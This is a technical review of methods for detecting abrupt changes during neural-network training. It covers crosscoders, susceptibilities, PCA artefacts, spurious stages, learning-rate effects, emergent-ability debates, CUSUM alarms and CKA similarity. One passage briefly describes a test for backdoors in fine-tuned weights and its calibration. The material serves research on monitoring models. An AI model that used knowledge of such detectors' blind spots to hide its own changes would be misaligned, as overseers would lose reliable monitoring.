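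To check for this, they took each feature that seemed to exist only in the chat model and measured how well its direction could explain the base model's activations. With the standard penalty, the crosscoder had 3,176 "chat-only" features, and most failed the check. BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest feature activations in each batch of data instead of penalising length, largely solved the problem.

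Complete shrinkage could make a feature that grows steadily during training seem to appear suddenly. Ge and colleagues used neither the standard penalty nor BatchTopK, but their penalty also shrinks decoder norms. As a check, they trained simple classifiers for each feature to predict from one checkpoint's activations whether the feature was active. The classifiers' errors correlated at −0.87 with the decoder norm. The norm is therefore a good guide to a feature's presence in general, but such a correlation could easily miss a weak early stage that the penalty had removed.

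### Features that the dictionary misses

The opposite error, missing a real change, may be more serious for safety. A crosscoder is trained to reconstruct activations as accurately as possible, so it uses its dictionary for common, strong patterns. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Delta-Crosscoder* that fine-tuning on a narrow subject often produces small, rare changes in the activations that greatly alter behaviour. Leaving out such a change barely increases the reconstruction error. They report that standard crosscoders consistently missed the important features in this situation, and that BatchTopK did not help.

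Their version also trains the dictionary to reconstruct the difference between the two models' activations, using only part of the dictionary to do so. With this change, it recovered relevant features in 10 models whose altered behaviour the researchers already knew. The method compares two models, so it would be harder to apply to 32 checkpoints, which form 496 possible pairs and differ mostly because of ordinary learning.

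A crosscoder for a whole run is also retrospective, because it needs the activations of all its checkpoints at once. Adding a checkpoint means fitting a new dictionary, and memory and computation grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints. When Ge and colleagues halved the number of checkpoints to 16, they found the same overall trends but with coarser timing. Comparing only the latest checkpoint with an earlier one would be practical during training, but it would lose the longer history.

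### How each part responds to each token

The susceptibility of an attention head to a token describes how the head would respond if that token became slightly more common in its context. The term comes from physics, where magnetic susceptibility measures how much a material's magnetisation changes when an external field changes slightly. In a neural network, the data correspond to the field. Susceptibilities use neither a dictionary nor a set of weight directions.

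Nobody has to retrain the model on altered data to measure this. As in estimates of the LLC, an algorithm moves the weights randomly around a checkpoint. It records φ, the rise in the overall loss when only the head's weights change, and ℓ − L, the loss on the token minus the average loss. The susceptibility is

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L),

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the two quantities tend to rise together. Suppose there are just two equally likely disturbances. One changes nothing. The other raises the overall loss by 0.2 and the token's loss by 1.0, so ℓ − L rises by 0.8. The covariance is 0.04 and χ is −0.04. A negative value means that damaging the head hurts this token more than most, so the head normally helps to predict it. A positive value suggests that the head normally makes the token less likely.

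Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Towards Spectroscopy* for every attention head in a 14-million-parameter Pythia model and for 780,000 tokens in context, which gave each token a list of numbers, one per head. They linked each token to those with the most similar lists, then searched for groups of tokens with many links to each other and few to tokens outside the group.

There were 510 clusters, and most had a clear theme. The model's responses depended on how a token was used as well as which token it was. An asterisk used for multiplication was in a different cluster from one used to mark italics, and the letters h, u, y, o and w shared a cluster when they were variables after a multiplication sign. About half of the clusters (50.8%) matched a feature from sparse autoencoders trained on a larger Pythia model. This is reasonable support from an independent method, but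 the other clusters could be either discoveries or mistakes.

In Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, the tokens in these clusters still tended to stay together, but new searches produced only 241 to 358 clusters. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling may be harder in larger models, or that distances between longer lists are noisier. If so, the method loses detail as models grow, even though one would expect larger models to contain more structure to find.

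### An unexpected structure in a small model

Gordon and colleagues studied finished models. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) tracked how susceptibilities changed in the two-layer language model whose training Hoogland and colleagues had divided into stages. They mapped the tokens at four checkpoints using UMAP, a method that places points with similar lists of numbers near each other.

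The map widened between steps 9,000 and 17,500 as the induction heads formed and tokens that continue a repeated pattern moved away from the rest. Wang and colleagues then looked for other large changes and noticed that spaces following other spaces had separated from the main body by step 9,000. They were arranged roughly by how many spaces came before them, so the model had apparently learned to distinguish and count them. Three other runs with different seeds developed similar maps.

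This is one of the closest results in this area to an unforeseen discovery within a training run. Nobody had described the structure before, and no benchmark would have tested for it. But people found it by eye, on a map where they had coloured tokens by eight categories chosen earlier, including spacing. Wang and colleagues have no explanation for how the counting works, and they note that their tokenizer makes separate space tokens unusually common. Because UMAP can distort distances, they relied on large features of the map and checked them against averages of the original numbers.

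### When the whole model shows nothing

Averaging over a model's parts can hide a change, just as averaging over examples can. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, trained a transformer to predict the motion of colliding grains. They measured its susceptibility, or how it would respond if the data contained slightly more states with strong collision forces. For the attention heads alone, the susceptibility was positive early in training, meaning that more collisions would have raised the loss. It then quickly became negative, just as the model's errors on colliding grains fell. The susceptibility of the whole model stayed flat.

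The researchers chose collision force because they knew collisions were the hard part of the task, so they measured a skill chosen in advance rather than searching blindly for changes. Most of the computation goes into sampling, so testing many candidate quantities would add little, but someone would still have to list them.

Unlike the other two methods, susceptibilities need only the current checkpoint, so developers could in principle compute them during training. The computation required is a serious obstacle. Gordon and colleagues used between 16 and 40 H200 GPUs per model for up to five days, and their largest model had only 1.4 billion parameters. The results may also depend on the sampler. Hitchcock and colleagues did not systematically test how its settings affected their results, and Ji and colleagues had already found that the usual settings for LLC estimates could move a model's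 weights too far from the checkpoint.

Another difficulty is deciding what value is normal, since earlier runs may not be a reliable guide. In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, Truong (2026) trained small transformers on modular addition, briefly tripled the weight decay at various checkpoints and measured the effect on test loss 500 steps later. Fifteen internal measurements, such as statistics of the weight matrices, helped to predict how checkpoints within a run would differ in their response. Truong then used the measurements to pair checkpoints from different runs that should respond alike. The measurements appeared to do this 16.1% better than loss and weight size alone, but 30% of placebo trials, which shuffled the extra information between runs, did at least as well. The measurements were not susceptibilities and the networks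 were tiny, but a measurement that tracks progress well within one run may still need recalibrating before developers can use it to flag unexpected changes in the next.

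## When does ordinary training look like a transition?

Ordinary training produces convincing false alarms in several ways. A detector's output therefore means little until researchers compare it with the same detector's output on a null model, a process they know contains no transition. A control that exposes one kind of false alarm may miss the others.

### Steps and logarithms of steps

Suppose a measured quantity follows a bell curve with variance 1 and mean ln t, where t is the training step. The mean rises ever more slowly, and no step is special. The physics detectors approximately follow the quantity's Fisher information, which is 1/t² when we measure time in steps but 1 everywhere when we use logarithmic time.

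The total variation distance is about 0.27 between steps 1,000 and 2,000, but about 0.004 between steps 100,000 and 101,000. The output of a detector that compares checkpoints 1,000 steps apart would therefore peak at the start of training and stay near zero later. With checkpoints at steps 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on, every neighbouring pair would be about 0.27 apart and the detector's output would be flat.

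A logarithmic time axis can mislead in the other direction, as it can with slopes of the LLC curve, by making a steady drift seem to speed up towards the end of the run.

The control is to compute the curve against both training steps and logarithmic time. Suppose that the mean in the first example also jumps by one standard deviation between steps 50,000 and 51,000. In steps, this jump is no faster than the ordinary drift around step 1,000, so a linear plot shows two features of similar height. In logarithmic time, the drift has a constant speed and the jump is about 50 times as fast, so only the jump stands out. A broad hump that appears on only one axis is therefore weak evidence of a transition.

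### Smooth curves from a random walk

Researchers often use PCA to draw a training run as a path in two dimensions, and it is tempting to read a turn in the path as the start of a new stage. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what such a plot looks like for a process with no structure at all. In a random walk, each position is the previous one plus a random step:

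x_t = x_(t−1) + ξ_t,

where the steps ξ_t average zero. They assumed many more dimensions than steps, which is normal for a neural network's weights. One might expect the variance to spread evenly over many components. Instead, the share of component k is

6 / (π²k²),

which gives 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third.

The path is also smooth. Over a walk of n steps, the position at step t along component k is proportional to cos(πkt/n). This happens because positions closer together in time share more of their past steps, a pattern that slow waves summarise best. In a simulation of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the paths matched the formula closely.

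The first component moves from one extreme to the other, which looks like steady progress. The second moves away from its starting value and then returns, turning exactly halfway through the run. Plotted against each other, they form a parabola, the simplest of the Lissajous curves (the curves produced by plotting one such wave against another). The third component turns one third and two thirds of the way through the run. Anyone who treated these turns as boundaries between stages would divide pure noise into two or three stages.

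One way to check a turn is to repeat the analysis on the first half of the run. A random walk's turn moves to the new midpoint, while a turn caused by an event at a particular step should stay near that step.

Even specialists can mistake random motion for systematic drift. The blog post *the purposeful drunkard* describes plotting the output of an algorithm that samples weights around a checkpoint, the kind researchers use to estimate the LLC. The plot had a strange regular shape, so the writer and a colleague concluded that the sampler must be drifting in some hidden direction, although every large-scale measurement looked stable. A random walk later turned out to produce similar plots.

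A reader's comment on the post suggests scrambling the data to break its correlations and comparing the PCA eigenvalues before and after. This test would be too easy to pass, because even a random walk is strongly correlated in time. A better null model is a random walk made by randomly flipping the signs of the differences between successive checkpoints and adding them up again. This preserves the size and order of the steps but removes any consistent direction.

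### What the null model leaves over

Training can differ from a random walk without going through a transition. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein followed ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, through 150,000 training steps. The principal components of its path through weight space mostly matched those of a random walk, but the first was larger than the random-walk formula predicts, particularly near the end of training. They infer that the network moved in a consistent direction for long stretches. Steady drift is enough to explain this result, so it is evidence of learning but not of a transition.

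In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) found a more informative turn in small transformers trained to infer a linear rule from examples. Each model saw rules from a fixed set of between one and 32,768, except for one model that received unlimited new rules. Models with an intermediate number of rules first approached a general method that works for any rule, then specialised in the rules they had seen. This change appeared as a turn in the second component of a PCA on the models' outputs.

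Carroll and colleagues warn that such turns are not necessarily meaningful, and say they trust theirs only because the loss on unfamiliar rules also changed direction. In runs of 150,000 steps, that loss was lowest at step 14,700 for the model with 128 rules and at step 34,400 for the one with 512. A random walk would not explain why the turn comes later with more rules. Olsson and colleagues saw a turn while induction heads were forming, and it has similar support because the in-context learning score changed in the same window.

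When Carroll and colleagues used only evenly spaced checkpoints, the paths looked fairly different from those with logarithmic spacing.

Not every parabola should be dismissed. A commenter on the blog post conjectures that when development happens in stages, PCA tends to place the second component's turning point at the midpoint of development, even if that is far from the midpoint in training steps. The commenter had proved only part of this and advises caution.

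### Stages from a straight line

Clustering algorithms and state models can only describe a run as a series of stages, so they report stages even when the change is gradual. If a quantity rises at a constant speed from 0 to 1, a clustering algorithm with five groups places boundaries at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. With four groups, the boundaries move to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Boundaries that move whenever the number of groups changes probably don't mark real transitions.

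Choosing the number of states with a statistical criterion doesn't solve the problem. Suppose there are 1,000 checkpoints and each measurement has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The variance within a single state is about 0.086, compared with only 0.0058 within each of five equal states. Using five states instead of one therefore improves the fit, measured as 2 ln L, by about 1,000 × ln(0.086/0.0058), or roughly 2,700. The Bayesian information criterion's penalty for a hidden Markov model's extra parameters is only about 220, and the four switches between states lower 2 ln L by about 50. The criterion therefore strongly favours five states, even though training had no distinct stages.

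The error was to consider only models with discrete steps. A straight line with the same noise fits better than the five-state model by about 850 and needs far fewer parameters. Anyone who reports stages should therefore compare them with a smooth trend fitted to the same data. This would be a useful test of the five-state map of ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, where the weight norms grew throughout training.

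The same problem arises in economics. *Spurious Factor Analysis* (Onatski and Wang, 2021) examines large collections of drifting data series that have no common cause. A few principal components explain nearly all the variation in these series, and the standard information criteria then wrongly indicate that a few shared factors drive the data.

A segmentation can even be accurate and still not indicate a reorganisation. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also studied a random walk with a constant pull towards its starting point,

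x_t = (1 − α)x_(t−1) + ξ_t.

At first the random walk moves away as if there were no pull. Later the pull balances the random steps, and the walk wanders at a fixed distance of 1/√(α(2 − α)). For α = 0.001 and steps of length 1, this distance is about 22, and the change comes after about 500 steps. This behaviour has been described as "two distinct phases", but the walk follows the same rule throughout. Weight decay exerts a similar pull, so a state model that tracks weight norms could show a growth stage and a plateau stage even in a network that had learned nothing. Simulating the pull without any learning would show how much of the pattern the pull explains.

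### Changes that the developers scheduled

Developers change the training process during a run, most commonly by adjusting the learning rate, and this affects the weights and outputs. In a warmup–stable–decay schedule, the rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run and falls at the end.

The learning rate limits how sharply the loss can curve. On a loss of ½μw², one step of gradient descent at learning rate η multiplies the weight w by 1 − ημ. If the curvature μ exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. In many networks, the largest curvature, known as sharpness, rises to about 2/η and then hovers there. Halving the learning rate doubles this limit. Developers normally train language models with more complicated optimisers, so the exact threshold may not apply to them.

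Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, looked for this effect in five language models with public checkpoints. Computing the curvature directly required too much compute, so they estimated it by adding random noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. In the two models with a warmup–stable–decay schedule, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, the estimate was flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once the learning rate began to fall. They believe the decay causes the rise, but acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

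A detector based on loss geometry could easily raise an alarm at that point. The model would have changed in a way that affects later fine-tuning. When Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned SmolLM3 checkpoints from the decay phase, the models lost more of their general abilities than earlier checkpoints did. But the developers chose when to start the decay phase, so the alarm would not be evidence of a spontaneous reorganisation.

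Lowering the learning rate also affects a model's outputs. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that doing so at the end of training improved the loss by about 2.45%, whatever the batch size, in models that generate text by gradually filling in or correcting a corrupted sequence. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) describes considerable gains during decay phases that began at three different points and used the same data as the stable phase, so new data can't explain the gains.

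Developers often change several things at once. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a Tamil-first language model whose training loss dropped at the start of the decay phase. At the same point, the learning rate began to fall, the training data mixture changed and the maximum text length doubled from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens. The report acknowledges that the loss curve can't show how much each change contributed to the drop.

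The learning rate schedule can also affect when a change appears to happen. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares runs of a 135-million-parameter model with and without weight decay. When the learning rate fell only during the last 10% of training, the run with weight decay finished behind. When it fell during the last 30%, that run overtook the other. According to the paper, the advantage had built up earlier but needed a long period of small steps to become visible. If so, a sudden improvement may appear only once the learning rate has fallen far enough, long after the underlying learning took place.

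Developers can separate these causes by training two copies of the model from a checkpoint saved just before the learning rate starts to decay. One copy continues at a constant rate and the other at a falling rate, with the same data in the same order. A change that appears only in the copy with the falling rate depends on the schedule. Developers can test a new data mixture the same way.

Changes in a model's geometry are hard to interpret even when their cause is clear. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) varied the final learning rate and compared several geometric measures with the loss. The similarity between the vectors the model uses to choose output tokens followed the loss. Two other measures, one of the same vectors and one of the last layer's activations, changed inconsistently.

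Unplanned instability also causes alarms. Of the 50 runs in *PolyPythias*, only two had sudden loss spikes, and they were also the only two with unusual final accuracy for their size. Both were models with 410 million parameters. Plotting the detector's output alongside the learning rate, data mixture, loss spikes and restarts takes almost no effort and would explain many such alarms.

### Jumps that the score creates

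The best-known dispute about false transitions concerns emergent abilities, which small language models lack and larger ones seem to acquire suddenly. The dispute is about changes with model size, but the same argument applies to changes over training time.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose that a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, independently of the others. If the answer has L tokens and the score requires all of them to be right, accuracy is p^L. The average number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p), which changes in proportion to p. For five tokens:

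| Chance of getting one token right | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a perfect answer | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Average number of wrong tokens | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The bottom row falls steadily, while the middle row stays low and then climbs. A small test set makes the climb look more sudden, because a model that is right 3% of the time may score zero on 20 questions.

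Schaeffer and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. As model size increased, accuracy jumped, but the number of token errors in the same outputs fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under just two metrics. One required an exact match with the target text, and the other gave full marks only if the model ranked the correct option first.

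A detector that uses no predefined behavioural metric can also make gradual change look sudden. If it checks whether two checkpoints write identical ten-token texts, the probability of a match is the product of the probabilities of agreement at each token, so a gradual change in each can look like a sudden break.

### Replies to the mirage argument

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) disputes how Schaeffer and colleagues counted emergent abilities. Part of their analysis used an "emergence score", the total improvement divided by a typical change between neighbouring model sizes, with a threshold of 100. The survey points out that models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get an emergence score of only 8.5, despite the obvious jump at the end. It also argues that some tasks, including modular arithmetic, still show discontinuities under other metrics.

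*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested the argument on intermediate checkpoints, using two collections of exam questions. Accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score (a squared error on the probabilities) all began to improve once the training loss fell below a certain level, so a continuous score doesn't always remove the bend. But the paper plotted these scores against loss, which falls slowly late in training, so a bend that looks sharp could still take many thousands of steps. The same researchers' definition of emergence, as quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), requires only that an ability be absent at higher loss and present at lower loss, which a gradual improvement could satisfy.

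Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* because they intervened inside the models. They gave Pythia models tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence of numbers and recorded the probability of the correct next token, which stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. When they imposed the attention patterns of the 16 most influential heads from the later checkpoint on the earlier one, they recovered most of the improvement, so the jump reflects an internal change. These checkpoints are mostly 1,000 steps apart, so it is uncertain how sudden the change was.

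Overviews such as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describe the question as contested, but the two sides are partly answering different questions. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a jump in a strict score is poor evidence of a jump in the model, so anyone who sees one should check the probabilities of individual tokens. Baherwani and colleagues showed that some jumps still appear in those probabilities.

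### What repeated seeds settle

Training the same model again with a different random seed shows whether a change is typical of the training recipe or specific to one run. Baherwani and colleagues studied ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Every model at the two largest sizes succeeded on the repetition task, though at different training steps, while some of the smaller models never did. A change can therefore be real in one run even if it happens much later in other runs, or not at all.

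Averaging such runs would hide the jumps, just as averaging over examples does. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found a similar effect across model sizes. They trained small transformers to add numbers, using hundreds of random seeds, and tested them on longer numbers than those in the training data. At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that succeeded and one that failed. As model size increased, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result switched suddenly from failure to success. A researcher who trained one model per size would probably see a jump and conclude that the ability requires that size, even though some runs with smaller models had learned it.

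Zhao and colleagues also took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights, and trained it further with 80 random seeds. When multiple-choice questions made up a tenth of the data, some models learned the answer format and others never did. The models' losses also fell into two groups, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that they formed a single group (p < 0.001). Because loss is a continuous score, the clusters were not an artefact of scoring. This result complicates the views of both camps, since the difference between models is real but the apparent size threshold is partly due to chance.

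Failure to replicate a change is weak evidence against it. If a real reorganisation happens in 30% of runs, there is about a one-in-three chance that it will appear in none of three further runs (0.7³ = 0.34).

Successful replication across seeds can also mislead, because the new runs share the old schedule. Sharpness will rise in every seed when the learning rate falls, and every random walk of the same length turns at its midpoint. *PolyPythias* reports consistent learning phases across seeds and model sizes, with boundaries near steps 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. The phases are therefore not an accident of one run, but all 50 runs used the same number of steps and the same type of learning-rate schedule. Only runs with a different length or schedule could show whether the phases come from the model's learning or from those settings.

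## Do the detectors notice a change that is known to be there?

A detector can also miss a real change, and matching its output to events afterwards can't show how often this happens. Hoogland and colleagues, for example, started from boundaries in the LLC curve, so they would have had no reason to look for a reorganisation that didn't show up in the curve. To count misses, researchers need runs in which they know from another source what changed and when. POLCA's arithmetic test came close to this because the researchers knew about carrying, but they also used that task to choose the method's settings.

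### Turning a curve into an alarm

Most of the methods so far produce a curve that somebody studies after training. A monitor has to decide at each new checkpoint whether to raise an alarm, without seeing later ones. Statisticians call this online change-point detection. A standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which dates from 1954:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − μ − k).

Here x_t is the measurement at checkpoint t, μ is its normal average and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum starts at zero, and the alarm goes off when it exceeds a threshold h. This sum detects rises, and a second sum with the signs reversed detects falls.

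Suppose μ is 0, k is 0.5 and h is 2, all in standard deviations. The measurements 0.2, −0.3, 1.4, 0.9 and 1.8 give sums of 0, 0, 0.9, 1.3 and 2.6, so the alarm goes off at the fifth checkpoint. Three high measurements in a row trigger it, although none of them is remarkable alone. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half the shift to be detected, which gives the shortest average delay for a given rate of false alarms.

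Raising the threshold h makes false alarms rarer but delays the detection of real changes. With k = 0.5 and independent, normally distributed measurements, a threshold of 4 gives a false alarm about every 340 checkpoints and detects a shift of one standard deviation after about 8. A threshold of 5 gives a false alarm about every 930 checkpoints and detects the same shift after about 10.

Small shifts are much harder to catch. According to the survey by Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, the best achievable delay when false alarms are rare is roughly

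ln(A) / D,

where A is the average time between false alarms and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions after and before the change. For a bell curve whose mean shifts by δ standard deviations, D is δ²/2, so a shift one tenth as large takes 100 times as long to detect. With one false alarm per 1,000 checkpoints, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 1,400 checkpoints, roughly nine times as many as Pythia has.

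Monitoring more signals produces more false alarms. If each of 20 signals has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each of 1,000 checkpoints, the expected number is 20 × 1,000 × 0.001 = 20. If the signals are correlated, the alarms may cluster, but the expected number stays the same. Reducing that number to one requires lowering the chance to 0.005%. By the formula above, this adds about 6 checkpoints to the detection delay for a shift of one standard deviation, and about 600 for a shift of 0.1 standard deviations.

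These calculations assume that measurements are independent and vary around a stable average, but neither is true during training. If k is 0.5 and a signal drifts upwards by 0.01 standard deviations per checkpoint, its average exceeds μ + k after 50 checkpoints. From then on, the sum tends to grow until the alarm goes off, even though nothing abrupt has happened.

Developers can instead set the threshold using control runs, but the controls have to resemble the run being monitored. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a test for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. Its threshold was the highest score among clean models trained with one recipe. Two other clean models, trained at a quarter of the learning rate, scored 5% and 6% above the threshold. Rescaling each model's weight changes to a typical size removed both false alarms, and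 the test still caught every backdoored model in that experiment.

### A decline that the loss did not reveal

*Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (Kakati, 2026) reports the most direct test of label-free monitoring. Kakati trained small image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers called features. The images were simulations of a particle depositing energy in a detector. Each image depended only on the particle's energy, two coordinates for the shape of the deposit, and random graininess.

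The encoders learned without labels, using a reduced version of the LeJEPA method. In each step, an encoder received pairs of images with the same three factors but different graininess. Training rewarded it for giving both images in a pair similar outputs, and a second term, SIGReg, pushed the distribution of outputs towards a bell curve so that they didn't all become identical.

Because Kakati knew the factors, he could measure at every checkpoint how well the features represented them. He froze the encoder, fitted linear formulas that predict the factors from the features of 4,000 images, and tested the formulas on 2,000 others. He called the average R² of the predictions readability. In nine of the ten default runs, readability rose, then fell abruptly by 0.14 to 0.28 and never returned to its peak, while the training loss kept falling throughout.

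Nobody had planned this decline, and its cause is still unknown. Across 147 runs with various settings, Kakati found 56 declines, and all but one affected almost the same combination of the three factors. In the 13 runs he examined most closely, two other combinations stayed almost perfectly readable. The decline also appeared with more flexible, nonlinear readouts. It disappeared when the two images in a pair had only partly matching shapes, and it never occurred in ten runs of a different training method that reconstructs hidden parts of an image.

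Kakati tracked eleven signals that need no labels, including the loss, SIGReg, the spread of the features and several measures of their geometry, in 25 declining runs and 10 that didn't decline. By eight of the signals, the declining runs looked better than the others at every checkpoint after the decline began. Two signals gave mixed results, and only α-ReQ made the declining runs look consistently worse. The two groups weren't perfectly matched, because the declining group contained more runs with the default distribution of shapes. For six of the eight signals, though, the result from 40 epochs after the onset didn't depend on which point in the other runs he used for comparison.

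One of the eight was RankMe, a measure of effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that the features use. RankMe divides the strength of each direction (its singular value) by the total and takes the exponential of the entropy of these shares. If three directions have strengths of 8, 1 and 1, the effective rank is about 1.9. If the strongest falls to 4, the effective rank rises to about 2.4. A network's most prominent feature can therefore lose half its strength while the network's score improves, since effective rank measures how evenly strength is spread across directions, not what the features represent.

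### Late alarms and late checkpoints

Kakati then applied CUSUM and two similar alarm methods to every signal. He set each threshold 10% above the highest value in four control runs, which used a different distribution of shapes and did not decline. An alarm counted as timely if it came within ten epochs of the onset, before or after.

The best pairings of signal and method caught 9 of 26 declines in time, which is a little better than chance. The timely period covers three checkpoints, so a detector that raised one alarm at a random checkpoint in every run would catch roughly three to six of the 26. Kakati also identified the best pairings after seeing the results, from about 160 combinations of signal, method and calibration. Of the three signals that reached nine, SIGReg raised false alarms in 2 of the 13 runs without a decline, and the other two did so in 5 to 7.

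Developers also use such signals to choose which checkpoint to keep. In the declining runs, choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss or the highest RankMe always gave one from after the onset. Its readability was a median of 0.21 below that of the best available checkpoint, the same gap as when taking the last checkpoint. Choosing by α-ReQ tended to give early checkpoints, which lost little readability in the declining runs but some in the others.

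### An accidental detector that worked

One version of LiDAR, another of the eleven signals, did detect the declines. LiDAR sorts images into groups and measures how evenly the differences between groups spread across the feature directions, after discounting variation within each group. The images in a group normally share the same shape and energy, as those in a training pair do. Kakati first used, by mistake, groups whose images had the same energy but each had a newly drawn shape.

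With these groups, CUSUM caught between 23 and 25 of the 26 declines in time, depending on a small technical constant, and raised at most one alarm in the 13 other runs. With the normal groups, it caught at most one decline. The mistake helped because the groups differed mainly in energy, so LiDAR's strongest direction tracked energy. The decline made energy harder to read, which weakened that direction and made the spread more even.

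Building these groups for ordinary training data would require knowing which factors matter and being able to change one while holding another fixed. The accidental detector was also narrow. When Kakati added noise to the features of non-declining runs, a CUSUM alarm went off in time in 12 to 14 of 21 runs if the noise was in the direction that encodes energy, but never if it was in the direction that encodes shape. LiDAR also rises during the decline, so anyone who used it as a quality score would still have preferred the worse checkpoints.

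This success shows that the features contained enough evidence for a timely alarm, but the general-purpose signals mostly failed to capture that evidence. It also illustrates a risk of validating a detector on a known change, since researchers can easily build knowledge of the change into the detector.

Kakati cautions that his results come from one image generator and small encoders, mostly with 0.7 million parameters. He tried only three alarm methods, and others might do better on the same signals. A readout he didn't try might also recover the lost factors, so the experiment shows that the factors became harder to read, not that the information was gone. He also didn't test the LLC, crosscoders or the detectors that compare output distributions, so their miss rates on this decline are unknown.

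### Testing measures of similarity

The signals in Kakati's study describe one checkpoint at a time. A representation-similarity measure compares the activations of two networks, or two checkpoints, on the same inputs. The most popular is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) proposed for this purpose. Let X and Y be tables of activations with one row per input and one column per neuron, shifted so that every column averages zero. The linear version is

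CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 if X and Y differ only by a rotation or a uniform change of scale, and 0 if no neuron in one is correlated with any neuron in the other. Swapping neurons doesn't affect it, which avoids a common problem with comparing weights.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, proposed that a measure of representation similarity should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and ignore those that don't. They took the last layer of BERT, an early language model, and deleted its principal components one by one, starting with the smallest. They counted the damage as detectable once the measured distance exceeded the typical distance between two networks trained with different random seeds. To check the damage, they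 trained a simple classifier to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the remaining components. Its accuracy was 80% before any deletion, and guessing would give 50%.

| Measure | Share of components deleted before detection | Classifier accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

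Projection-weighted CCA, which looks for the most correlated combinations of neurons, was the most sensitive but did badly at ignoring unimportant differences. It measured a greater distance between the seventh layers of two networks with different seeds than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network. The Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of activations to fit the other and measures the remaining gap, was a reasonable compromise.

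CKA misses small components because it weights each component by its squared variance. Suppose one component has a variance of 10 and another hundred have a variance of 0.1 each. Deleting the hundred removes half the total variance, but CKA falls only to √(100/101), or about 0.995. *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) repeated the deletion test on an image classifier and found an average detection point of 99% for CKA, compared with 90.25% for the paper's own measure.

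These percentages would be lower for a monitor that follows a single run, because it can use the normal distance between neighbouring checkpoints as its baseline, which is probably much smaller than the distance between seeds. The ranking of the measures could also change.

### Large drops in similarity without a change in function

CKA can also raise false alarms. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) proved that moving a subset of the points, or even a single point, far enough can greatly reduce CKA. They moved some of the activations in an image classifier's last hidden layer without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA fell almost to zero, although the same linear classifier could still label both the original and the altered activations with more than 90% accuracy.

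Davari and colleagues also retrained a network to produce chosen patterns of CKA values between its layers, including one shaped like a Christmas tree. Its accuracy on test images stayed between 85.3% and 85.7%, compared with 85.9% originally. Ordinary training doesn't optimise for CKA, so this shows only that CKA can change this way with little effect on accuracy. Outliers do arise naturally, however. The paper cites earlier work in which a few dominant inputs caused a striking pattern of similarity in large networks.

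Recent work has found further reasons for caution:

- If there are many more neurons than inputs, CKA approaches 1 even for unrelated random data, according to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024). A debiased version corrects this.
- Adding irrelevant noise to one of two otherwise identical representations can lower CKA, as *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows.
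- Some changes to the weights leave a network's function exactly the same but alter its activations. In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026), debiased CKA between a network and such a copy was 0.90 to 0.94 instead of 1. This was still far above the 0.36 to 0.54 between different architectures.
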